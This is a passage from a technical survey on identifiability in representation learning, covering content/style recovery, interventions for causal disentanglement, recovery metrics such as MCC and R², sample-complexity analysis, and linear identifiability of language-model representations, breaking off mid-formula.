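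A proof can rely on a condition that is not necessary for its result. The content theorems for unpaired data assume domain variability, which always fails when content is continuous and independent of style. Even then, two domains can determine one content factor and one style factor, so domain variability is not necessary. Invertibility is necessary for recovering the factors from an image, because without it two settings of the factors could produce the same image.

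### A general test

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a test that applies to many classes of models, and *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to data from several domains. The test concerns re-codings, which are invertible functions h that replace the true factors z with new numbers h(z).

1. List the re-codings that the class of mixing functions allows. If g is the true mixing function, h is on this list when the function that first undoes h and then applies g also belongs to the class.
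2. List the re-codings that the class of factor distributions allows. For h to be on this list, the distributions of h(z) in the various domains must together satisfy the model's assumptions.
3. Find the re-codings that are on both lists. If all of them are harmless, such as reorderings and rescalings, the factors are identifiable up to those changes.

The test works because any other model that fits the data comes from such a re-coding. If the other model has mixing function ĝ, the re-coding is h(z) = ĝ⁻¹(g(z)), which turns the true factors into that model's factors. Since the other model belongs to the class, h is on both lists.

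The converse also holds. Suppose a harmful re-coding h is on both lists. A model with factors h(z) and mixing function g(h⁻¹(·)) then belongs to the class and produces the same image as the true model, since g(h⁻¹(h(z))) = g(z). No amount of data can distinguish the two. Squires and Ravikumar, like Yi and colleagues, state only sufficiency in their theorem, although Squires and Ravikumar separately prove that re-coded models fit equally well. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, had already proved both directions for invertible mixing functions that can all produce the same set of images. For such classes the test gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and the hard part is working out the two lists.

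Yi and colleagues also simplify the second step. A re-coding turns one set of domain distributions into another exactly when it does so in one reference domain and preserves the log density ratio between that domain and each of the others. This is why density ratios appear in many of the proofs, including the proof that style can be recovered as a block.

The test can fail when the noise mechanism is unknown. Suppose a hidden factor has two values and the observation is 0 or 1. In one model, the factor takes its first value with probability 3/4. The first value produces a 1 with probability 2/3, and the second always produces a 0. In another model, the two values are equally likely and produce a 1 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Both models produce a 1 half the time, but Squires and Ravikumar show that no re-coding of the factor, even a random one, converts either model into the other. Their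 theorem excludes such cases by requiring all candidate models to share one known noise mechanism, such as normal noise with a given covariance matrix.

Whether a re-coding is harmless depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a task has the same answer under all equally good models exactly when none of the remaining re-codings changes that answer. For example, component-wise recovery is enough for testing whether a learned factor is independent of an observed variable, because the result is the same after any invertible rescaling of the factor. It is not enough for adding 1 to the factor and generating a new image, because the effect of adding 1 depends on the scale.

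### The test on a small model

In one example, a content factor c and a style factor s are observed through two features in two domains. The mixing function can be any invertible matrix. Both factors are normal with mean 0 and independent within each domain. Content has variance 1 in both domains, while style has variance v₁ in the first and v₂ in the second.

The class of mixing functions allows every invertible linear re-coding, because another matrix can always undo it:

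ĉ = a·c + b·s and ŝ = p·c + q·s.

The factor distributions add two requirements. The variance of ĉ must be the same in both domains, so

a² + b²·v₁ = a² + b²·v₂.

And ĉ must be uncorrelated with ŝ in each domain n, so

a·p + b·q·vₙ = 0.

If v₁ and v₂ differ, the first equation makes b zero. Because the re-coding is invertible, a is then nonzero, so the second equation makes p zero. Only rescalings remain, so the factors are identifiable. If v₁ and v₂ are equal, the first equation always holds. With both equal to 1, for example, ĉ = 0.8c + 0.6s and ŝ = −0.6c + 0.8s meet every requirement. In this class, the factors are therefore identifiable if and only if the style variance differs between the domains.

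The class contains both identifiable and non-identifiable models, so a counterexample shows only that the assumptions do not guarantee recovery for every model in the class.

### Dropping one condition at a time

In the equal-variance case, where content and style are both normal and each has the same distribution in both domains, a model can rotate one into the other, and adding more domains of the same kind does not help. A change in the style variance between domains is enough to rule out this rotation, and so is replacing the normal factors with non-normal ones, as long as the mixing is linear.

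Expanding a model class from linear to nonlinear mixing can add false solutions but cannot remove any. A counterexample for linear mixing therefore still holds when the class also includes nonlinear functions, and a guarantee for the larger class also covers linear mixing.

Suppose that the factors are separable but one style factor has the same distribution in every domain. For example, slant might be the only content factor, and the style factors might be hue, whose distribution changes between domains, and brightness, whose distribution does not. A model can then assign brightness to the content block and slant to the style block, and fit the data as well as the true model does. Brightness meets the definition of content used here because its distribution is the same in every domain. Adding more domains would not remove the ambiguity if brightness had the same distribution in those too.

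Pairs of images with the same slant but different brightness would still distinguish brightness from slant. A constraint that treats content and style differently might also do so, such as the assumption by Yan and colleagues that content influences more features than style does. A change in every style factor is therefore necessary for methods that have only unpaired data and no such constraint, but not for every method.

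A third example concerns Shrestha and Fu's requirement that the learned content have the same distribution in every domain. Suppose 3s make up 50% of the digits in the orange domain and 20% in the black domain, and the rest are 7s. The requirement then rules out the correct encoder, even with unlimited data. If the learned content still sorts the images into two groups, the groups must have the same proportions in both domains. If each group contains half the images, at least 30% of the images in the black domain must be 7s that the encoder treats as 3s. Other proportions can divide the errors between the domains, but the two error rates always add up to at least 30 percentage points.

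This method requires digit frequencies to be equal across domains, but some other methods do not. For example, training on pairs that share content does not compare content distributions between domains. The theorems for changing factors also cover a factor whose frequencies vary, as one more style factor, if it is continuous and there are enough suitable domains.

When a condition fails for only some factors, the data may still determine the others. Yi and colleagues study domains that differ only in how strongly they favour high or low values of certain factors. For normal factors with fixed variances, this means that only the means of those factors change. If there are three independent normal factors with variance 1, and only the mean of the first changes, the data determine the first factor up to scale and shift. The other two remain ambiguous because a model can rotate them by an angle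 that depends on the first.

### One intervention per factor

Exact results are easier to obtain for counts, such as the number of interventions needed to recover factors when some cause others. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the linear case, in which each factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and each observed feature is a weighted sum of the factors. The data consist of one dataset without interventions and several others, each with an intervention on a single factor.

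They prove that one perfect intervention per factor is enough to recover the causal graph, its weights and the mixing matrix, up to the order and units of the factors. They also prove that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. Their example has a cause u with variance 1 and an effect w = −u + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The observed features are

x₁ = −2w + 2u and x₂ = 2w − u.

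The only intervention lowers the variance of u to 1/4. A second model replaces w with e = w + u, which is just the noise, and writes the same features as

x₁ = −2e + 4u and x₂ = 2e − 3u.

In the second model the factors are independent in both datasets, so neither causes the other. The two models produce identical data for any noise distribution, so we cannot even tell from the data whether there is a causal link. A perfect intervention on the effect would distinguish the models, because it would make w independent of u, and w + u would then be correlated with u.

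"In the worst case" means that no method works for some choices of targets and parameters, though one may work for others. Squires and colleagues consider the case where the only intervention is on the effect. The data would then determine the graph and the target, but preliminary computations suggested that the weights and the mixing matrix would remain ambiguous.

A small example confirms this for normal factors. Let w = u + noise, where u and the noise have variance 1, and let the intervention replace w with a variable that has variance 1 and is independent of u. A second model can use u − 2w as the cause and w + 2u as the effect. The new cause has variance 5 in both datasets, and the intervention makes it independent of the new effect, as the model requires. If u and w are not normal in the dataset with the intervention, however, linear ICA can recover both from that dataset because they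 are independent there. A single intervention on the effect is then enough to identify two factors, but a single intervention on the cause never is.

The type of intervention also matters. With one soft intervention per factor, Squires and colleagues recover which factors cause which others, but they need perfect interventions to tell direct causes from indirect ones.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that one intervention per factor is also sufficient when the mixing function is nonlinear but the causal mechanisms are linear. One per factor is still necessary, because the class of nonlinear mixing functions includes the linear ones, for which fewer interventions are not enough. If the factors were directly observable, one fewer intervention would be enough.

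*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) uses more information about the data than variances and covariances, but in the worst case it still needs one perfect intervention per factor. When there are more factors than observed features, covariances alone are not enough, even with a perfect intervention on every factor, and the proof requires non-normal noise.

For general nonlinear mechanisms, the number of interventions known to suffice for identification is larger than the number known to be necessary. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes two perfect interventions per factor, while the linear counterexample shows only that identification can fail with fewer than one per factor.

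### A sufficient number of domains that is far from necessary

The gap is much wider in a theorem from *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026). The factors can depend on one another in any way, and the mixing is linear. The domains differ only in how much they scale each factor. They might be people whose brain networks interact in the same way but with different strengths.

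The theorem guarantees component-wise recovery of the factors from the covariance matrices alone, although a factor's sign may differ between domains unless the scales within each domain all have the same sign. Its condition involves every product of four scales, including products that repeat a factor. With n factors there are n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24 such products, and the theorem requires that many domains with sufficiently different scales, which is 35 domains for four factors. Xu and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary, because it comes from a worst-case analysis.

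Counting equations and unknowns gives a much smaller lower bound. With four factors and four features, each domain's covariance matrix has 10 distinct entries, and each entry gives one equation. The unknowns are 16 entries of the mixing matrix, 10 variances and covariances of the factors, and 4 scales per domain, minus 8 that only set the units. Two domains give 20 equations for 26 unknowns, and three give 30 for 30. A method that uses only covariances therefore needs at least three domains, and the smallest number that guarantees recovery is between 3 and 35.

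Simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that, for typical data, identification needs far fewer domains than the theorem requires. They drew the scales at random and measured the MCC within each domain, averaging over five runs with 5,000 samples per domain.

| Factors | Domains required by the theorem | Domains in the simulation | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 715 | 10 | 0.998 |
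| 10 | 715 | 20 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 8,855 | 40 | 0.998 |

These scores don't establish a new minimum, because five random draws are unlikely to include the worst cases. For example, if every domain multiplied all the factors by one common number, a thousand domains would give no more information about the mixing than one.

Further assumptions about the factors can also reduce the number of domains needed. If the factors are uncorrelated, two domains are enough to recover any number of them, as long as the ratio between a factor's variances in the two domains is different for each factor. But methods that assume uncorrelated factors can fail when the factors are correlated. In the simulation with ten correlated factors and 20 domains, one such method had an MCC of only 0.82.

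Some real datasets have enough domains to meet even the theorem's count. Xu and colleagues applied their method to brain scans of 565 people, treating each person as a domain and looking for five factors, for which the theorem requires 70 domains. Some of the factors they found were strongly correlated, in one case with a coefficient of 0.96, whereas the competing methods returned almost uncorrelated ones. The true factors are unknown, and having enough people does not guarantee that the factors' scales vary as the theorem requires.

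## How recovery is measured, and what limited data and wrong assumptions do to it

The theorems assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a correct model. No experiment meets all three conditions, so researchers have to measure how well a trained model recovers the true factors. The usual scores also rely on assumptions. When these fail, a score can be high for a representation that mixes the factors or low for one that separates them.

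### How the scores work

To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), researchers match each true factor with one learned variable and average the correlations across the pairs. R² measures how well a regression on the learned variables predicts the true factors. Researchers fit the regression on one part of the sample and compute R² on the rest.

A less common score, DCI-D, also starts from a regression but measures how much each learned number contributes to predicting each factor. It equals 1 if every learned number contributes to only one factor. With two factors, a learned number whose contributions split 90 to 10 scores 0.53.

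Joshi and colleagues tested these scores on representations that they constructed from formulas instead of training a network. Any misleading result therefore comes from the score and not from poor training. Some of the worst results were:

| Representation | Score | Value | What it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of strongly correlated factors | MCC | up to 0.97 | factors not separated |
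| One of ten independent factors kept | MCC | 1.0 | nine factors lost |
| Each factor spread over ten numbers | MCC | about 0.65 | factors separated |
| Five factors mixed linearly into 50 numbers | DCI-D | about 0.80 | factors not separated |
| Random noise, half as many numbers as samples | MCC | 0.83 | no information |

The MCC averages only over the pairs it can form, so one perfect pair is enough for the perfect score in the second row. R² is only about 0.1 in this case because the representation doesn't predict the other nine factors.

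Losing a factor is harmless if the remaining ones determine it. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so an encoder that outputs only current and resistance has lost no information. Joshi and colleagues found that such encoders still get a lower R², and they consider this a limitation of all current scores. But a regression flexible enough to multiply two numbers would predict the voltage perfectly, so the lower score seems to come from the choice of regression.

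The last row reflects chance correlations, which occur in any finite sample. The MCC selects the largest of them. For m learned numbers and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise scores at least about √(2·ln m / n), and they advise against using the MCC when m is more than a tenth of n. But their formula gives very different scores for the same ratio of m to n, such as 0.48 for 10 numbers and 20 samples and 0.08 for 1,000 numbers and 2,000 samples. The measured scores were also well above the formula's estimates, which they attribute partly to small samples. Their other advice, to compute the score for a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples, is safer. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise in all their tests.

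### When the true factors are correlated

A small example shows how correlation between the true factors can raise the MCC. Let z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the learned numbers be z₁ + 0.5·z₂ and 0.5·z₁ + z₂. The correlation between the first learned number and z₁ is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The second learned number has the same correlation with z₂, so the MCC equals that correlation. The last column of the table gives the MCC for a different encoder, which outputs the sum and difference of the factors.

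| Correlation of true factors | MCC, first encoder | MCC, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The first encoder mixes the factors in the same way in every row, but at a correlation of 0.9 its score is almost perfect. When two factors are nearly equal, most weighted sums of them correlate strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of any linear mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. The last column is an exception because the difference between two nearly equal factors correlates only weakly with either.

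They recommend R² for correlated factors. Linear R² is 1 for both encoders in every row, so it is not evidence that the factors are separate.

Dependence also complicates tests for leakage between blocks. Suppose content c and style s are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If an encoder outputs exactly c, its output predicts style with an R² of 0.64, although no style has leaked. A clearer test is to predict the learned content from the true content. If the prediction is perfect, the learned content contains nothing else. For an encoder that outputs c + 0.5·s, the R² of this test is 0.96, and adding the true style as a predictor raises it to 1, which reveals the leak. Predicting the true content from the learned content is still necessary to check that no content is missing.

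### Image quality and variety

FID compares generated and real images by the distribution of their features in a pretrained classifier. Two models that generate the same distribution of images therefore have the same FID, even if they divide the images into content and style differently. Factors are non-identifiable when such pairs of models exist, so FID cannot detect non-identifiability.

The model that rotates slant and stroke thickness by a style-dependent angle gets as good an FID on its translated images as a correct model would. The rotation leaves the joint distribution of slant and thickness unchanged, so the translated images as a whole have exactly the distribution of the target domain.

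Diversity scores usually rely on LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the activations of a trained network. These scores can rise when style leaks into the learned content, so a high score is not evidence that the model has separated content from style.

Photographs rarely allow a more direct test, because nobody has recorded the true pose, lighting and fur colour of every animal. With breed labels or a separate pose estimator, researchers can check whether a translation preserves one property, but not whether a whole block of learned numbers is free of influence from the other block.

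### How many samples recovery takes

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a formula for the number of samples needed to recover d factors using an auxiliary variable such as the domain label:

n = C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²·Δ).

Here ε is the allowed error (1 minus the MCC), and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. Δ measures how much the factor distributions differ between the two most similar domains, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. C is a constant that depends on the problem. According to the theorem, this many samples are sufficient and, up to a constant, necessary. Halving the error would take four times as much data, and doubling the number of factors would take about twice as much.

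The theorem assumes independent factors, a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, encoders of limited complexity, and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss on the sample. An extension covers ordinary gradient descent if the loss has no bad local minima.

The proof does not establish the stated rate. It requires the gap between the achieved loss and the best possible loss to shrink in proportion to d/n, but its final inequality still contains a term proportional to √(d/n), which is much larger when n is large. With this term, the error shrinks only as n^(-1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Jiang attributes the same √(d/n) rate for the loss to a 2022 analysis by Lyu and Fu.

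A more basic problem is that a positive Δ does not guarantee that the factors are identifiable. The three round clouds centred at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Δ of 0.5, yet a model can rotate the factors by 45 degrees and still fit every domain perfectly. Its MCC within each domain is 0.71, however much data it is trained on. Jiang's argument that the stated number of samples is necessary uses the same kind of data, with normal factors whose means change across domains while their variances stay fixed. The theorem would need a stronger condition, such as the variability assumption that requires 2n + 1 domains.

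The experiments do not support the predicted rate either. With ten factors and five domains, increasing the sample from 500 to 10,000 should have cut the error by a factor of about 4.5. In the best of Jiang's 15 training configurations, the fitted trend was a fall of 0.4%, and in the others the error rose. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation, noting that the error did fall when training started near the true solution, though only from 0.58 to 0.51. Having too few domains may also have contributed, since the general theorem requires 21 to recover ten changing factors.

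Other experiments appear to confirm that the required sample grows with the number of factors and shrinks as Δ increases. They lead to a rule of thumb of 500·d/Δ samples for an MCC of 0.9, or 5,000 samples for ten factors when Δ is 1. This rule is not a safe basis for planning how much data to collect. In a separate test with exactly these values, the MCC was between 0.35 and 0.47, and longer training mostly lowered it. Jiang's definition of the MCC also lets several learned numbers match the same true factor, so an encoder that outputs ten copies of one factor would score 1.

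### Models that are almost right

Even with unlimited data, a guarantee may depend on an assumption that is only approximately true. For example, a theorem might show that the factors are identifiable when the mixing function is a polynomial. But *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* explains that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, including the wrong solutions that exist for general functions.

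Some polynomial therefore comes within 0.1% of a wrong solution at every pixel, which is less than the rounding error in an ordinary digital image. The theorem excludes wrong polynomials that fit exactly, but it doesn't exclude one that fits this closely. If the true mixing function is only close to a polynomial, the true factors have no advantage over the wrong ones, because polynomials can approximate both equally well.

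*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between how much a class of functions can represent and whether the factors are identifiable. It also proves a form of approximate recovery for mixing functions slightly outside the assumed class, apparently the first such result for nonlinear mixing. The result assumes independent factors and unlimited data. Timilsina and colleagues' bound for imperfect orthogonality addresses a similar problem for content and style.

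### A real system with known factors

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods on real images from a light tunnel, a box with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. The researchers set five inputs, which are the true factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of two polarising filters. A network trained with labels recovered all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

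One of the methods they tested, from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, uses one intervention per factor. They ran it on 60,000 images whose factors followed the causal model the method assumes and, for comparison, on images from a noiseless simulator with the same inputs.

| Images | MCC | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
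| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

The simulated images look much like the real ones. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. The lamp flickers and the camera adds its own errors, and the relative strength of these effects depends on the filter angles. The noise therefore depends on the factors, which violates the usual assumption of independent additive noise.

They also tested the method by Yao and colleagues that compares several views. One view contained a sensor reading that followed the second filter's angle almost perfectly, but the method still failed to separate the two angles. Most of the methods in the study failed even on the simulated data.

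### Noise that depends on the factors

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study this kind of noise theoretically in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*. In their example, the hidden factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer and the observation is a chest X-ray. The disease may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, which changes many regions of the image at once. Different regions then remain dependent even among patients in the same disease state.

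This violates an assumption of earlier theorems, which divide the observed features into three groups that are independent once the hidden factor is fixed. To see how they work, suppose a patient is either healthy or ill, and a feature in one group appears in 20% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. The joint distribution of the three groups then yields a matrix whose eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.7. Because these differ, we can separate the two states, but we can't tell which one is the illness.

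If the groups are still dependent, the matrix changes. Li and colleagues show that its eigenvalues move by at most κ·P, where P bounds the change in the matrix and κ measures how much errors grow when working back from the features to the hidden factor. In the example, the two states stay distinct if each eigenvalue moves by less than 0.25, which is half the gap between them.

From this, Li and colleagues derive exact recovery of the factors as a block when the violation is small. Independent factors and structural sparsity then make the recovery component-wise. For larger violations, they prove that the error is at most

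(κ·P + κ̂·P̂) / c.

The hats refer to the learned model, and c is large if small changes in the factors clearly change the distribution of the features.

These results are of little use for continuous factors. If the feature becomes steadily more common as the disease gets worse, the eigenvalues fill an entire interval. With no gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, the exact theorem doesn't cover even the smallest violation. Normally distributed noise also blurs the factors, and undoing the blur can amplify errors without limit, which makes κ infinite and the error bound uninformative.

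Li and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with three Gaussian factors, Gaussian noise and nine features. Their variational autoencoder, which models noise that depends on the factors, had the highest MCC when the violation was small and the highest R² when it was larger. Removing either the noise's dependence on the factors or the sparsity penalty lowered both scores.

However, the test is easier than it appears. Half of each feature's signal comes directly from the factors, and the other half from the part of the "noise" that depends on them. Together the halves form an ordinary signal, and the remaining noise is independent of the factors. The three groups of features are still dependent because they share a disturbance, but the test does not cover the harder case in which the factors change the strength of the noise, as in the light tunnel.

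### Checks in practice

Training the same model with several random seeds is an easy first check. In the light tunnel, five runs on the real images produced very different causal graphs, which would have signalled a problem even if the true factors were unknown. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs can reach the same wrong solution. On the simulated images, each of the five runs produced a graph with exactly two errors.

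Researchers can also test a model on a held-out domain. They keep the learned mixing function and content distribution fixed, fit only a new style distribution, and check whether the model reproduces that domain's images. This test would detect the problem in the earlier two-pixel model that mixed content with style, but it would miss a rotation of content by a style-dependent angle, because a model with that rotation fits every possible domain.

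Researchers can measure recovery directly on artificial data with known factors, and it helps to use the same data to check the score itself. They can score a random representation and a deliberate mixture of the true factors. If the mixture scores almost as well as the trained encoder, a high score is not evidence that the encoder has separated the factors. The artificial data should also match the real application in number of domains, sample size and noise. The gap between 0.891 and 0.285 in the light tunnel shows how much a missing source of noise can matter.

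A real system with known inputs avoids that problem, but it may be much simpler than the intended application. Gamella and colleagues therefore argue that a method that fails in the light tunnel will probably fail on more complex systems, but that success there doesn't guarantee success on those systems.

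## What is fixed about a trained network's representation

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn nearly the same representation even if neither has found the factors that produced the data. Nelson and colleagues formally define agreement between the networks as statistical identifiability and recovery of the factors as structural identifiability, with a tolerance ε.

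Let f and f′ be the encoders of any two models that reach the lowest possible expected loss. Their representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of maps, to within ε, if some map T in that class satisfies

‖f(x) − T(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

The class might contain all invertible linear maps, only rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only reorderings and sign changes. Structural identifiability compares each encoder with the true factors z(x) behind the input instead of with another encoder:

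‖T(f(x)) − z(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

Up to a rigid map, two encoders that are each within ε of the truth are within 2ε of each other, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse is false. For example, if we use least squares to fit a straight line to a curved relationship with unlimited data, every run gives the same line. Its slope is therefore statistically identifiable, even though the line doesn't match the true relationship.

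### The last layer of a classifier or language model

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove statistical identifiability for a large family of networks. Each network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has a vector w(y) of the same length for each possible label y. The probability of a label is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·w(y′)),

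where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of one). In an image classifier, y is the class. The representation f(x) is the last layer before the scores f(x)·w(y).

Suppose two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label.

1. For two labels a and b, take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominator cancels, so
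 (w(a) − w(b))·f(x) = (w′(a) − w′(b))·f′(x).
2. Choose M pairs of labels and make the differences w(a) − w(b) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀ·f(x) = L′ᵀ·f′(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = A·f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹·Lᵀ is the same matrix for every input.

The diversity condition requires M pairs of labels for which both matrices are invertible. This takes at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand numbers, so it has more than enough labels. A classifier with ten classes and 512 numbers in its last layer cannot meet the condition, because ten label vectors have at most nine linearly independent differences.

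The result is purely statistical because its proof does not involve the true factors. But it implies that if one model's last layer is an invertible linear function of the true factors, so is the last layer of every model with the same probabilities.

Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the weighted sums of two representations that correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if the representations differ only by an invertible linear map. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each layer to its main directions of variation. Across models, the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers, as expected. But the four models have representations of different lengths, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

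### One neuron, one direction or a whole subspace

A linear ambiguity means that two models can compute the same scores from different neuron values. Suppose the last layer has two neurons with values (2, 1), and a token has the vector (3, 4). The token's score is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. A second model replaces the first neuron with the sum of both, so its values are (3, 1), and subtracts the first entry of every token vector from the second, so the token's vector is also (3, 1). The score is still 3·3 + 1·1 = 10, and the two models' scores match for every other input and token too.

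If the first neuron in the original model responds to French text and the second to the past tense, the first neuron in the new model responds to both. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a neuron to mean the same thing in another training run.

Researchers can use a direction to read a quantity from a representation or to change it. To read a quantity, they use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons. In the original model, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives the French neuron's value. In the new model, the weights (1, −1) give the same number, since 3 − 1 = 2. To change a quantity, researchers add a vector to the representation. Adding (1, 0) increases the French value by 1 in both models. The direction (1, 0) in the original model therefore corresponds to two directions in the new one, (1, −1) for reading and (1, 0) for adding.

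Angles between directions can also change. Adding (0, 1) in the original model corresponds to adding (1, 1) in the new one. The vectors for French and past tense are perpendicular in the original model and 45 degrees apart in the new one, so their angle is not evidence that the two properties are unrelated in the model.

A subspace (all the weighted sums of a few directions) has a counterpart of the same dimension in every equivalent model. If ten readings together contain everything one model represents about language, the ten corresponding readings in any equivalent model do too. But neurons 1 to 10 in one model usually don't correspond to neurons 1 to 10 in another.

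Removing a subspace is less safe than reading it. A common way to remove one is to project the representation onto the directions perpendicular to it. If the original model has the values (1, 1), removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The new model has the values (2, 1), and removing (1, 0) also leaves (0, 1), but this corresponds to (−1, 1) in the original model. The projection therefore sets the French value to 0 in one model and to −1 in the other, so the two models no longer make the same predictions.

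| In one model | In an equivalent model |
|---|---|
| value of one neuron | usually a weighted sum of several neurons |
| output of a linear probe | same output, from a probe with other weights |
| two parallel differences between representations | still parallel |
| lengths and angles | can change |
| subspace | subspace of the same dimension |
| removal by perpendicular projection | can have a different effect |

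### Linear properties that all equivalent language models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to language models that fail the diversity condition or have representations of different lengths. Suppose a representation consists of three numbers, but all differences between token vectors lie in one plane. The part of the representation perpendicular to that plane never affects the probabilities, so it can contain any function of the text, however nonlinear.

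They prove that two models have the same output distribution if and only if the part of each model that affects the probabilities differs by an invertible linear map. The dimension of this part, which they call the model's effective complexity, is therefore the same in every model with that distribution.

They then ask which linear properties carry over. One example concerns a question appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if one matrix Q and one vector b satisfy

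f(text + question) = Q·f(text) + b

for every text. Under the diversity condition, an equivalent model has f′ = A·f, so

f′(text + question) = A·Q·A⁻¹·f′(text) + A·b.

Under the diversity condition, either all models with the same distribution represent a given question linearly, each with a different matrix, or none of them do. Without diversity, this is still true if the linear property involves only the part of the representation that affects the probabilities.

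A linear probe on the text alone can therefore predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if the question came next. The probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong.

Another example is the observation that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part that affects the probabilities, the differences are parallel exactly when some non-zero number β satisfies

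log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β · log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

after every possible text. One could therefore detect this geometry from the output probabilities without looking inside the model.

Outside that part, equivalent models need not share any parallel structure, and large distortions there could hide such structure in plots of the main directions of variation. Yet these plots often show parallel differences in real models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes some equivalent models more likely than others.

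The theorem could explain why a linear property found in one model reappears in another, but not why it arose. It requires the models to share a vocabulary and have exactly the same distribution. Separately trained models would have the same distribution if they all matched that of real text. They cannot match it exactly if some texts never occur, because these models give every text a positive probability.

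### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Training makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model small, but never exactly zero. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from linearly related.

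In this construction, one model places the inputs for each label in a cluster near that label's vector. A second model arranges the same clusters differently. As the label vectors grow longer, both models assign almost all the probability for each input to the same label, so their predictions converge while the arrangements stay different. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

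A similar rearrangement appeared in two image classifiers that represented each image with only two numbers. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The two classifiers' predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this experiment shows that equally accurate models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. In another experiment, with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

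KL divergence is insensitive to unlikely labels. Lowering a label's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion hardly affects the divergence but lowers the label's log probability by 13.8, and the linear theorem depends on log probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the models' scores (logits) directly, after subtracting each model's average score for the input. They prove that a small enough mean squared difference in scores guarantees a high CCA correlation, provided the scores vary enough in every direction of the representation.

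A small KL divergence also guarantees this if every label has probability at least τ > 0. The squared score distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But when the labels are 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the multiplier is at least 23 million, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. In experiments on images with labelled attributes, the attributes stayed linearly readable in students trained to match the teacher's scores. Students trained with KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose this property.

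### Earlier layers

The linear theorem covers only the last layer. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for earlier layers by treating the rest of the network as a decoder that turns the layer's representation into the output. The decoder must be smooth and invertible on its range, and it must nearly preserve small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. The possible representations must also form a convex set, one without holes or dents.

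1. Suppose two models have identical outputs. Encoding an input with the first model, applying its decoder and then undoing the second model's decoder gives the second model's representation of that input.
2. The map from one representation to the other therefore changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)².
3. A theorem in geometry shows that a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly. Such a map is rigid.

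The representations consequently agree up to a rigid map, to within

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

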